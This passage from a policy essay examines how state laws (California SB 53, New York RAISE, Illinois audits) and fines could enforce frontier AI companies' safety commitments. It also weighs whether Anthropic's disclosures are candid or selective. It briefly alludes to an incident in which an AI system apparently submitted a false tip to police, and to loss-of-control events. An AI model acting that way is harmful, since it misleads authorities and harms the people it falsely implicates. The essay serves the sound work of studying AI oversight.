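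The deadlines help only once a company knows what happened. California's 15-day deadline starts when the company discovers the incident, so it would not have shortened the two months in the Philadelphia case. The term "critical safety incident" in SB 53 also covers only serious events, such as a loss of control that injures somebody, so a false tip would probably not qualify.

The duty to follow a published framework applies only to what the framework contains, so a company that promises less has less to violate. Unless Anthropic writes the 14-day wait into its framework, skipping the wait would probably not violate that duty, although SB 53 separately forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. OpenAI's framework, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, applies "in some cases" to models that the company uses only internally.

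Fines are small compared with what a breach might be worth. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit for a first violation is the same, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Suppose a company has annual sales of $50 billion, doubling every year, and keeps 10 per cent as profit. If skipping one required wait brought this growth forward by a single day, it would add about $137 million in sales over the next year, or $14 million in profit. The maximum fine would be too small to deter this even if the company were certain to pay it.

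Customers could punish the company much more severely. If exposure cut the same company's sales by 1 per cent for a year, it would lose about $72 million in profit, and a 19 per cent chance of exposure would be enough to deter the breach. The laws may therefore deter companies more by exposing breaches than by imposing fines.

Audits could raise the chance of exposure, since an auditor can look for breaches that nobody has reported. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes the state's audit requirement as the first of its kind. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings puts AI systems that build their own successors less than a year away. If that is right, the first audits would come after the period when the companies' promises mattered most.

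### Candour or selection

Anthropic's disclosures fit two different accounts of the company. One treats them as costly signals, because a company that meant to cheat would be foolish to give METR's staff free access to its offices and let them publish without a veto. Anthropic also held back products it could have sold, and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause that any customer can see. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission.

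Some of these setbacks are smaller than they look. Lifland's model suggests that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. METR's finding embarrassed Anthropic over its August report, but Anthropic is about to sell shares, and it may not be hurt by an independent evaluator announcing that its models are improving twice as fast as before.

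On the other account, Anthropic discloses a great deal but chooses what to disclose. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession in September that the company's reports run to hundreds of pages but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The "factor of 2" sentence is the best evidence for this reading. Support for regulation does little to settle the matter for any company, because supporting a bill takes little effort and the rules would bind its competitors too. This applies to OpenAI's support for mandatory national rules and a California bill on standards for AI auditors, even though a company planning to cheat might oppose such measures.

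A redaction by itself proves little about an AI company, because trade secrets are so common in the industry. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that if sellers could prove good news, buyers would assume the worst of any who stayed silent, but this does not hold when silence has an innocent explanation. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies hold alarming evidence and always withhold it. If 5 per cent of the others withhold theirs to protect trade secrets, a company that withholds evidence is 69 per cent likely to be hiding something alarming. If 60 per cent of the others do, the likelihood falls to 16 per cent.

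Someone with the full text could better judge Anthropic's explanation by comparing the withheld evidence with the published evidence. The explanation would look sound if the two were about equally alarming, but like an excuse if Anthropic had mostly withheld the worst of it. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full text.

The 14-day wait offers another test. If a competitor released a much better model on the third day and Anthropic's logs showed that it still waited, Anthropic would have kept its promise when breaking it was most tempting. Waits that Anthropic had no reason to cut short would be poor evidence for either account.

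Evaluators could also search a random sample of internal logs for incidents and check which ones the company had already disclosed. Some incidents leave traces outside the company, such as a false tip on a police website, while others never leave its computers. A candid company would have disclosed similar shares of equally serious incidents of both kinds, rather than mainly those that outsiders were likely to find.
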